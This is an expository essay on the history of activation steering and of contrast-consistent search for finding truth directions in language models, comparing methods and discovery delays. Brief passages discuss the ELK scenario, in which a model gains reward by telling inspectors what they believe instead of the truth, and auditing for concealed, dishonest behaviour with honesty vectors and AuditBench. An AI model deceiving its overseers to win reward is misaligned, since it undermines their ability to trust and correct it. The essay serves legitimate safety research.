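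Finding a vector was not always quick. The team spent about an hour looking for one that would make GPT-2-XL write in French. One attempt, "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is", produced English text in which an "appelle" was a kind of horse. A reader then wrote a very short notebook that spliced fragments of bilingual sentences so that each sentence began in English and switched to French at a different point. The resulting 56 additions made GPT-2-small produce text that looked vaguely French.

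GPT-2-small wrote poor French when steered. Given a prompt already in French, it wrote nonsense and drifted into Spanish, so a better vector could not have made it fluent. Adding difference vectors also worked on GPT-2-XL, but only at close to full strength, where they probably replaced most of the original activations.

So the model's limits partly explain why the French was poor, but the team got no French at all because they missed a choice of prompts that somebody else soon thought of. They had the right method, working code and an hour to try it. One short attempt is therefore a weak test, even of a technique that takes only an afternoon. A researcher who tried subtraction on GPT-2 in 2019 and happened to start with French could reasonably have concluded after an hour that the method didn't work, and nobody would have heard about it.

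### Comparisons with other methods

The October 2024 version of *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) claimed the best results to date at reducing toxicity and at turning negative film reviews positive. Many of the competing scores came from other papers, some of which used different models. For the 2025 version, Turner and colleagues ran standardised tests and withdrew the claim.

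| Method | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, /pol/ posts | Reviews turned negative | Reviews turned positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.127 | 0.323 | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Prompting | not tested | not tested | 26.5% | 24.6% |
| Activation addition | 0.101 | 0.305 | 39.5% | 34.9% |
| Best method tested | 0.090 | 0.205 | 47.1% | 45.9% |

The best method, which combines the outputs of several language models with a classifier, had the best score in every column. Activation addition also made the writing less fluent. On posts from /pol/, an internet forum known for abuse, measured disfluency rose from 19.3 to 48.0, while for the best method it stayed near 19. But activation addition beat prompting at changing the sentiment of reviews, using only one pair of one-word prompts as data.

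A difference vector from one pair of prompts is noisy because "Love" and "Hate" differ not only in sentiment but also in spelling, frequency and the words that tend to follow them. Contrastive activation addition reduces this noise by averaging over many pairs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of positive and negative examples of a behaviour, such as factual and made-up answers. It added the average difference at every position after the user's prompt, with a positive coefficient to strengthen the behaviour or a negative one to weaken it.

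Suppose three pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −2) and (3, 1). Their average is (3, 0), because the accidental differences in the second number cancel out. Averaging only helps if the pairs share a direction, though. The differences (4, 0) and (−3, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), which points partly against (−3, 1), so adding the average could push some inputs the wrong way.

Braun tested contrastive activation addition on 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. The steering vector worked more reliably when the individual difference vectors in a set agreed more closely with their average. It also worked better when its direction clearly separated the positive examples from the negative ones. Changing the wording of the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Braun concludes that many behaviours do not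 correspond closely enough to a single direction, a problem that more data would not fix.

Other recent work also finds that steering works unevenly. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how early optimism faded as researchers found that results varied with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts steering failures by cause. In the most common type, the activation already pointed away from the steering direction. This type made up 30 to 90 percent of failures, depending on the model family. The paper attributes it to the model not representing the concept for that prompt, in which case stronger steering is unlikely to help.

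A straight line may also be the wrong path for steering. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, explains in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* that adding a vector works when the concept lies along a straight line in the activations. Weekdays lie on a circle, so a straight path from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle, where there are no days. Goodfire proposes following the curve instead.

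### Reading works better than steering

The largest early comparison is AxBench. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts, generated 144 training examples for each, and tried to make two small Gemma models bring the concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. A second language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

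score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three ratings is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5. Wu and colleagues also used AUC to measure how well each method could detect a concept in existing text.

| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.741 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
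| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

Difference in means, the averaged difference vector described earlier, came first at detecting concepts but far behind prompting at steering. Its average steering score was 0.239. The lowest possible score above 0 is 1, so at least three-quarters of its answers scored 0, which means they failed completely on at least one of the three criteria. The linear probe detected concepts just as well but scored less than half as high at steering, which fits the earlier point that the best vector for detecting a property may not be the best one for adding it.

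The detection result is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that only counted words, without looking inside the model, reached 0.914. In this test, the words alone were usually enough to identify the concept.

AxBench also has a bias towards narrow topics. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically generated labels, which they admit often describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) makes a similar criticism and adds that the test instructions were sampled at random rather than designed for each concept. Prompting has an obvious advantage on narrow topics, because it is easier to prompt a model to mention a bridge than to prompt it to be correct.

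Some evidence supports that explanation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) presents a newer method that beat ordinary difference-in-means steering on AxBench by 75 to 151 percent, though prompting still scored highest. But on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion, the new method beat prompting on all three models in the study.

Prompting also had a bigger lead on the larger Gemma model. Averaged over layers, it scored 0.71 on the model with 2 billion parameters and 1.07 on the one with 9 billion, while difference in means scored 0.24 on both. In the 2024 version of Turner and colleagues' paper, prompting raised the toxicity of OPT, an older model, from 0.134 to 0.200, whereas activation addition lowered it to 0.112. If this pattern extends back to GPT-2, steering had its greatest advantage over prompting in the years before anybody tried subtraction.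 The delay may therefore have done more harm than the method's present ranking suggests.

### Closing the gap with prompting

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) examined why prompts work better than activation addition. They ran a model on the same answer with and without a steering prompt, then took the difference in activations at each token. The prompt changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas standard activation addition makes the same change at every token.

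Their replacement sets the strength separately for each token:

new h = h + α × max(0, w · h + b) × z

Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and w, b and z are trained so that the result imitates a successful prompt. Suppose w · h + b equals −2, 0.1 and 3 for three tokens. With α = 1, the method adds nothing to the first, a tenth of z to the second and three times z to the third. Heyman and Vandeputte report that the method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. However, it requires training on many of the model's own prompted answers, rather than just two prompts.

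Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, then compared 23 methods, including this one, prompting and fine-tuning. They measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, safety and truthfulness as well as fluency. No form of activation steering expressed the target concept better than prompting without also doing more damage. On the larger Gemma model, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that acts on every layer raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but performance on the normalised side-effect measures fell by an average of 0.12.

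The two results are compatible, because AxBench doesn't check whether a steered model can still do mathematics. Yang and colleagues also found that methods with trained vectors generally offered a better trade-off than those without training. When they gave the models instructions in other languages, steering often still worked, but the side effects grew. Their experiments cover only two small models. Most of the methods acted on a single fixed layer, so tuning the choice of layer might improve the results.

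Steering still has some practical advantages. A user can raise its strength gradually, which is hard to do with words, and it takes up no room in the prompt. But it requires access to the activations, which companies normally don't give to customers who use a model over the internet. The companies themselves can use it more easily. The best-known example is Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Turner later cited it as support for his January forecast, although Anthropic had found the direction with a sparse autoencoder and not by subtracting prompts.

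Steering may be more useful for checking models for hidden behaviour. In experiments on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, researchers used malicious instructions to make the models dishonest, then steered them back towards honesty. Adding the vector only to tokens on the dishonest side of a probe's boundary preserved the models' other abilities better than adding it to every token. An honesty vector also doubled the rate of discovery on AuditBench, a test of how well auditors can uncover behaviour that a model conceals. Side effects such as some loss of fluency matter less in auditing than in a product, because auditors can tolerate output that would annoy customers.

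## Vector arithmetic before 2023 in words, images and language models

Researchers were altering language models' activations to change their output as early as 2017, so steering in the broad sense was not late. Finding the vector by subtracting one prompt's activations from another's, which takes little compute, did come late. Every part of that method already existed in some form, and the length of the delay depends on which earlier work counts as the same procedure.

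### Words

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives each word a single vector, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. In its best-known result, described in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a vector closest to the one for "Queen". With invented numbers, (5, 4) − (1, 4) + (1, 1) = (5, 1), and the nearest word in the vocabulary is "Queen", at (5.2, 0.9).

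The calculation ends with that search, so no network goes on computing from the altered vector. Copying the method directly to GPT-2 would probably have failed, since Turner's team found that unprocessed word vectors had hardly any effect at a later layer.

### Faces

An image generator turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. In November 2015, *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* applied Mikolov's arithmetic to the latent vectors of generated faces. Using one example of each concept gave unstable results, but averaging the vectors of three examples worked consistently.

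A month later, Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, added an encoder, a second network that converts an existing photograph into a latent vector. They used 202,599 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person wears glasses. For each label, they averaged the latent vectors of the photographs that had the attribute and subtracted the average of those that didn't. When they added the result to another face's latent vector and generated the picture again, the person had glasses or a fringe. Researchers later used the same subtraction, called difference in means, on language models.

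White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, named one of these the "smile vector" and ran an online service that added smiles to photographs or removed them. Removing a smile also made faces look more masculine. The labels explain why. Men made up 35 percent of the smiling faces and 48 percent of the others. If s is the smile direction and m the male direction, subtracting the averages gives:

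smile vector = (s + 0.35m) − 0.48m = s − 0.13m

Subtracting this vector to remove a smile therefore adds 0.13m. White fixed the problem by duplicating photographs until the two groups had the same share of men.

White also wanted a vector to sharpen images, but the labellers had tended to mark dark photographs as blurry, so removing blur brightened the image. White therefore blurred the photographs artificially, encoded both versions and subtracted the averages. Turner's team later made the cheese vector in much the same way. White's attribute vectors also worked as probes, averaging 86 percent accuracy over the 40 attributes, against 87 percent for the best purpose-built system in the comparison.

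By September 2016, published papers had described the arithmetic, its use for both reading and editing, and some of its main pitfalls. White had also suggested using attribute vectors outside images, for example with molecules. The remaining step was to try the arithmetic inside a language model. This was less obvious than it sounds, because an image generator builds the whole picture from one vector and is trained on a wide range of such vectors. GPT-2 has a separate vector at every token and every layer, and it wasn't trained to handle changes to them. In *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation*, a version of their activation addition paper, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) say they were surprised that GPT-2 could handle such changes.

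### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a recurrent network rather than a transformer. It read text roughly one character at a time, updating a list of 4,096 numbers, called units, at each step. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

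Radford and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier for sentiment to these numbers, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. A cutoff on a single unit classified 92.3 percent of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The model wrote positive reviews when they held this unit at 1 and negative ones when they held it at −1, though some of the negative reviews still contained a cheerful sentence.

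This was steering, since replacing a unit's value is the same as adding a vector that is zero for every other unit. If the unit is at 0.2, setting it to 1 adds 0.8 along that one axis. The 2023 method differed in using a direction spread over many units and in finding it by subtraction. Both differences matter for GPT-2, whose design does not reserve particular numbers for particular properties. Radford and colleagues suspected that their network's design, which multiplies units one by one, may have encouraged it to represent sentiment in a single unit. Anyone who looked for a sentiment neuron in GPT-2 and didn't find one might have concluded that the technique worked only on the older kind of network.

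### Steering GPT-2 with gradients

In December 2019, a month after OpenAI released GPT-2-XL, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 by changing its activations. Their method needs an attribute model, which scores how well a text fits the wanted property. For topics this was just a list of words, and for sentiment it was a single-layer classifier trained on GPT-2's own activations. For each new token, the method works as follows:

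1. Run GPT-2 and score the text with the attribute model.
2. Work backwards through the network to find which small change to the stored activations of earlier tokens would raise the score most.
3. Make that change, and repeat three to ten times.
4. Predict the next token from the changed activations.

If H stands for the stored activations and ΔH for the change so far, each repetition computes:

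ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ

Here g is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, α is the step size, and γ controls how much the gradient's length affects the step. Used alone, this update soon produces nonsense that scores well, so Dathathri and colleagues also kept the steered model's predictions close to the unmodified model's. Starting from "The potato", the steered model wrote either a fond recipe or a warning that potatoes can kill, depending on the sentiment they chose.

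The method of Dathathri and colleagues lacked a fixed vector that the user could compute once and reuse. It ran three to ten backward passes per token, so a text of 100 tokens took 300 to 1,000. Activation addition needs two forward passes to make its vector and no backward passes. Dathathri and colleagues had already trained what amounts to a linear probe for sentiment, but they used it only to supply gradients. They could have tried adding the probe's direction to the activations, though directions from probes later turned out to steer poorly.

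Subramani, Suresh and Peters came closer still in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). They tested whether a single vector could make GPT-2-small write a chosen sentence word for word. They added a random vector z to the activations and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the sentence as probable as possible, leaving the model unchanged. Adding z in the middle layers recovered sentences almost perfectly, with scores above 99 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the target and gives 100 for a perfect match. Adding z to the token vectors at the bottom of the network scored only 34, and adding it just before the output scored 7.

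They then did the same arithmetic as the face researchers. They found a vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. When they added twice the difference to the vector for "the taste is excellent!", GPT-2 wrote "the taste is unpleasant." Ten reviews of each kind were enough for competitive results.

The remaining step was to take the vectors from the activations GPT-2 computes when it reads the reviews, which would have removed the need for gradient descent. Subramani and colleagues had already used such activations in a separate test of whether similar sentences have similar vectors. They averaged GPT-2's final activations over each sentence and got a correlation of 0.26 with human ratings, against 0.52 for their optimised vectors. That could have been a reason not to expect much from plain activations,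 but the averages came from the last layer, and their own results favoured the middle layers. They also wanted the model to reproduce exact sentences, which subtracting one prompt's activations from another's can't do, because it only gives a general push towards a topic or tone.

### Arithmetic on weights

In December 2022, the month before Turner's team tried the cheese vector, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, applied subtraction to a model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs. They fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further on one task, and subtracted the old weights from the new ones:

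τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original
θ_new = θ_original + λτ

The task vector τ is the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, and λ sets its strength. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, then τ is 0.03 for that weight. Setting λ to 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and setting it to −1 moves the weight to 0.47, in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on abusive comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model's weights.

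| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the slight rise means the edit did little damage. Subtracting the toxic task vector worked better than training on polite comments. Analogies also worked. A sentiment classifier for one site's reviews did better on a second site after the difference between models trained on unlabelled text from each site was added to it, and this required no labels from the second site.

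To get from there to activation addition, a researcher had to subtract activations instead of weights, which makes the fine-tuning unnecessary.

### One method, several lags

The table counts to Turner's post of 31 March 2023 and takes GPT-2-small as the first suitable model.

| If the procedure was known from | Published | Time since then | Discovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | January 2013 | 10 years 2 months | 4 years 2 months |
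| Attribute vectors for faces | November 2015 | 7 years 4 months | 4 years 2 months |
| The sentiment neuron | April 2017 | 6 years | 4 years 2 months |
| Plug and Play Language Models | December 2019 | 3 years 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
| Optimised steering vectors | May 2022 | 11 months | 11 months |
| Task arithmetic | December 2022 | 4 months | 4 months |

The first three lags are equal because GPT-2 was released after all three procedures existed. If the 2017 review model counted as suitable, the lags would differ, and the one for subtraction would be about six years. Subtraction would probably have worked on that model because positive and negative reviews differed so clearly in one unit.

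The delay is most reasonably measured from the face papers, because they used the same formula for the same purpose inside a neural network. By that measure, plain subtraction was about four years late in language models. Lack of interest in steering probably wasn't the reason, since Dathathri and colleagues were altering GPT-2's activations within a year of its release. A shortage of researcher hours doesn't explain the delay either, because people chose methods that took more work than subtraction. They seem to have assumed that a useful vector had to come from optimisation, so the delay looks like the result of a missing idea.

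Ignorance of the older work can't be the whole explanation either. Alec Radford was the first author of the 2015 paper on face arithmetic, the 2017 paper on the sentiment neuron and the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2. So at least one person knew both the earlier work and GPT-2 from the start, though he may have had higher priorities for GPT-2 than steering it.

### The argument over novelty

Turner's team published the GPT-2-XL results as a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. One reader called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, was less impressed. He looked for a discussion of task arithmetic and eventually found one sentence in a footnote. He wanted a proper comparison, preferably with experiments, and asked what the enthusiasm for the post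 implied about the forum readers' ability to notice progress published elsewhere.

Jacob Steinhardt, another machine learning researcher, who posts as jsteinhardt, argued more broadly that all of this work varies one idea, which is to find a direction and use it to control a model. In his view, it matters little whether researchers change weights or activations, because what works for one usually works for the other. It also matters little whether they find the direction by averaging or by training, because averaging is more or less one step of gradient descent. He concluded that the team had adapted well-explored ideas to a new use, and that calling activation additions "a new way of interacting" with language models could mislead readers.

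The claim about gradient descent is true of linear probes but not of the closest earlier work, by Subramani and colleagues. They computed gradients backwards through GPT-2's later layers to measure how a change would affect the output. Subtracting activations uses no information about those layers, so it was an open question whether the layers would produce sensible output from the result.

Turner replied that others had already steered language models by adding vectors, but that his team was the first to do it without optimisation, which made trials much faster. Another commenter pointed out that a task vector needs many backward passes over a lot of data, whereas a difference vector needs no backward passes and almost no data. Hendrycks asked whether difference vectors performed worse as a result, and the commenter agreed that it would be sensible to test this directly, for instance on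 toxicity.

Turner and colleagues later listed task arithmetic in a table of related methods, but their toxicity tests compare activation addition with five other methods and not with task arithmetic. The AxBench results of Wu and colleagues partly fill this gap. Fine-tuning steered much better there than difference in means, and adding a single task vector at full strength produces the fine-tuned model. Skipping fine-tuning therefore probably reduces performance. For a first trial, speed may matter more, because someone who can test a vector in minutes can try many that don't work.

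The argument shows that two research communities were not reading each other's work well, though not equally so. Turner's team had cited task arithmetic in its maze post in March, and the GPT-2-XL post cited Mikolov, Larsen and White, but many of its readers apparently didn't know that literature. In the other direction, jsteinhardt wrote in a separate comment that he read almost none of the forum's AI posts, because they seldom cited earlier work and he couldn't tell which ones were reinventing it.

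It is less clear that this separation caused the delay. Steinhardt said he would be surprised if nobody in text generation research had tried modifying activations, but neither critic named an earlier case of plain subtraction in a language model. Dathathri and colleagues based their method on one for image generators, but they adopted the version that used gradients.

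## Contrast-consistent search and finding truth without labels

Azaria and Mitchell could train a classifier for truth because they already knew which of their sentences were true. Nobody could label the answers to questions that a model can answer but people can't. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a truth direction without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, December 2022) introduced CCS before Azaria and Mitchell's paper came out, even though working without labels sounds harder.

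### Questions that nobody can check

Training can reward false answers. A model trained to imitate people also learns their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may write falsehoods the raters can't detect. Burns and colleagues argue that making the model more capable probably wouldn't fix this, because the problem is what the training rewards.

In December 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center published Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), a report on this problem. Suppose a model can predict that a bridge will collapse, but the inspectors who train it believe the bridge is sound and reward the answers they think are right. The model can get full reward by working out what the inspectors would say, and an honest answer about this bridge would reduce its reward. More labels from the same inspectors would not help.

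The ELK report treats this as a theoretical problem and asks for a solution that works even in the worst case, while Burns and colleagues thought experiments on existing models could provide some evidence. Collin Burns, the first author, also thought that a method without labels would be easier to trust later. If a method depends on human labels, its success on today's questions is little evidence that it will work on questions people can't answer. A method without labels works the same way on both kinds of question.

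### How the method works

CCS starts from a set of yes-or-no questions without answers.

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One text in this contrast pair is true and the other is false.
2. Run the model on both texts and save the activation at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
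4. Train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, so that the two probabilities in a pair add up to 1 and neither is close to 0.5.

The third step is necessary because the two texts differ most obviously in their last word. In this example with invented activations, the first number depends on that word and the second on whether the text is true.

| Text | Activation | After subtracting the average |
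|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

The average "Yes" activation is (5, 0) and the average "No" activation is (−5, 0). Subtracting each group's average from its activations removes the difference between the two words and leaves the difference between true and false answers.

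The probe then adjusts its direction to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

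In the last row, for example, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49. A probe trained only on the consistency loss could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for every text, and one trained only on the confidence loss could do so by labeling both texts false.

The first two rows have the same total, although they give opposite answers. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is "yes". For their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment was more accurate on the test questions. That choice uses the labels once and prevents any result from falling below 50 percent. With 400 test questions, random guessing scored this way would average about 52 percent. They also describe, but did not test, a way to choose without labels. If two statements are in opposite groups, joining them with "and" gives a false statement, so the group CCS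 puts it in must be the false one.

### Results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, reading comprehension, common sense and whether one sentence follows from another. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question without examples and takes the more probable answer. The calibrated version of zero-shot prompting moves the cutoff so that the model gives each answer equally often. They also trained a linear classifier with the correct labels as an upper bound.

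| Model | Prompting | Calibrated prompting | CCS | Classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 68.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 53.2% | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 87.9% | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | 62.8% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

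The average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat calibrated prompting by 4 points, about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and the classifier trained with labels. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt.

A 4-point gain could still mean that CCS recovers roughly what the model would have answered anyway. To test this, Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. On UnifiedQA, the accuracy of calibrated prompting fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. Correct answers before the question had a similar effect, so the unusual text may have confused the model's output rather than made it write something other than the answer it knew. The absurd answers mostly didn't mislead the other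 models.

Stronger evidence comes from a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. Burns and colleagues gave it Amazon reviews with no words missing, so there was little reason to expect its output to be informative. CCS classified 93.7 percent of the reviews correctly, compared with 71.6 percent for a method based on the output.

"Truth" here covers quite different tasks. For a film review, the "true" text is the one that ends in the right sentiment, and a model could get this right without any general concept of truth. But probes that CCS trained on one dataset usually worked on the others too. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy, slightly better than training separately on each dataset. The tasks therefore have some direction in common, whether or not it represents truth.

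### What the contrast pairs contribute

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They subtracted the normalised "No" activation from the normalised "Yes" activation in each pair, then found the direction along which these differences varied most. This is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique more than a century old. It averaged 70.1 percent accuracy, only about a point below CCS.

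Scott Emmons drew attention to this in May 2023, because other researchers were crediting the new loss with the results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) then compared the two methods' answers in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, and found that CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Since PCA ignores the consistency condition, they concluded that the condition has little effect.

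The second half of that conclusion goes too far. Let x be the score that a direction gives the "Yes" text and y the score it gives the "No" text. After normalisation both average zero, so the variance that PCA maximises is:

variance of (x − y) = average of x² + average of y² − 2 × average of xy

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which is a form of confidence. The last is large when x and y have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. A pair with scores 1 and −1 contributes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and a pair with scores 1 and 1 contributes nothing. PCA on contrast pairs therefore rewards much the same thing as CCS. The method needed each question to be asked both ways, but it did not need the particular loss that CCS used.

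Bolukbasi and colleagues had used a similar method on word vectors in 2016, as Burns and colleagues mention. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and used PCA to find a gender direction. They had to know which word was female to choose the pairs, but a researcher looking for truth can write both halves of a pair without knowing which is correct, so the method needs no labels.

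### How late it was

| What was available | Date | Time until CCS |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | October 2016 | 6 years 2 months |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 3 years 5 months |
| T5 | October 2019 | 3 years 2 months |
| GPT-J | May 2021 | 1 year 7 months |
| The ELK report | December 2021 | 1 year |

T5's release is the most convincing feasibility date. T5 is the earliest model on which CCS clearly beat prompting, by 12.7 points, and the software library that Burns and colleagues used also dates from 2019. RoBERTa is three months older, but CCS did slightly worse than calibrated prompting on it. Counting from T5, the discovery lag is about three years and two months. The practical lag may be shorter, because the T5 model had 11 billion parameters and would have been awkward for many academic groups to run in 2019.

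The result might have been different with GPT-2. Burns has said that CCS seemed less consistent on autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, and that he didn't understand why. GPT-2 is autoregressive. So is GPT-J, the only such model in the test, on which CCS reached 61.7 percent. The classifier trained with labels reached 78.1 percent, so GPT-J's activations contained much of the information and CCS failed to find it.

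Size can't be the whole explanation, because DeBERTa is smaller than GPT-J and did much better. Larger models do seem to help when the architecture stays the same, as Marks and Tegmark found for truth directions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for a newer method. On questions about common misconceptions, the method did moderately worse than training on correct labels when the Llama model had 8 billion parameters, but about as well when it had 70 billion.

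A researcher who tried CCS on GPT-2 in 2019 could easily have got nothing from factual questions. Film reviews would have been more likely to work, since GPT-2 small already had a sentiment direction. The weakness of the models is a reasonable explanation for why CCS wasn't tried on GPT-2, but a poor explanation for why it wasn't tried on T5.

Lack of attention explains more of the delay. The ELK report made this problem prominent among alignment researchers, and a working method followed within a year. Burns compares his problem to ELK, and the paper's acknowledgments list Christiano for discussions. If the report drew people to the question, lack of attention accounts for about two of the three years. But we don't know when Burns began, and he might have reached the question without the report.

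### How much of the step was an idea

At first, Chris Leong couldn't imagine how anyone would think of CCS. He still considers the work brilliant, but he later worked out how someone could have arrived at it. Someone who suspects that neural networks are surprisingly linear would look for a direction that represents truth. Linear probes were already a standard tool for finding directions, so they would be an obvious option. The probe would then have to be trained without labels, and a natural next step is to ask what properties truth has, such as that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

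Burns says he thought about the problem for some time and became convinced that something of this kind should be possible. His first experiments showed no signal for a while because many details had to be right. Then a version based on PCA worked some of the time. He made it more reliable, then replaced it with a search for directions that split the data into two clusters. He came to think of the method as a search for consistency only afterwards, and that led to CCS.

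Leong's reconstruction introduces this property near the end, as the key to the method, whereas for Burns it was partly an interpretation of something that already worked. Leong's route is still possible, but this suggests that a researcher could have reached a nearly equivalent method in 2019 without any theory of truth, by applying PCA to pairs of opposite answers.

Researchers seem not to have tried finding truth without labels earlier because they expected it not to work. Burns thought alignment researchers had neglected unsupervised methods because making a model truthful without any human supervision sounded impossible. He had been unsure himself whether unlabelled activations would allow anything better than chance. At least one experienced researcher expected CCS to fail and was surprised by the result. More work on probes with labels would not have corrected that expectation, so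 the missing idea was an important part of the delay.

Putting in long hours mattered more for CCS than for activation addition. Turner's first edit to the maze network worked, whereas Burns had to keep going through a run of failures. Discovering CCS probably required more than the afternoon it now takes to run.

### Other features that satisfy the condition

CCS relies on the claim that few features besides truth give a statement and its negation opposite answers. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss can't justify this. Take any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, and write h = 1 if it does and h = 0 if it doesn't. Now let p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The losses are:

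consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0

This probe has a perfect score and sorts the questions by their number of letters. A second theorem starts from any existing probe. Replacing both probabilities p with 1 − p on some questions flips the answers to those questions but, with a symmetrical version of the confidence loss, leaves the total loss unchanged. One can therefore produce any set of answers by choosing which questions to flip.

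The theorems show that such probes exist in principle, but not that they can be linear or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They added "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. The CCS probes they trained differed only in their random starting values. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, and many of the probes instead detected which word had been added, with 100 percent accuracy.

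A probe that detected only "Banana" would have a high consistency loss, because the word appears in both texts of a pair and the probe would give both the same probability. One of the researchers later explained that the probe was probably detecting a product of two features. Let d be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let l be 1 when the text labels the review positive and −1 when it labels it negative. The product d × l has opposite signs in the two texts, and subtracting the averages removes l but leaves the product. As with the colours in Othello-GPT, a linear probe can't multiply two features, so the model must already store the product as a direction.

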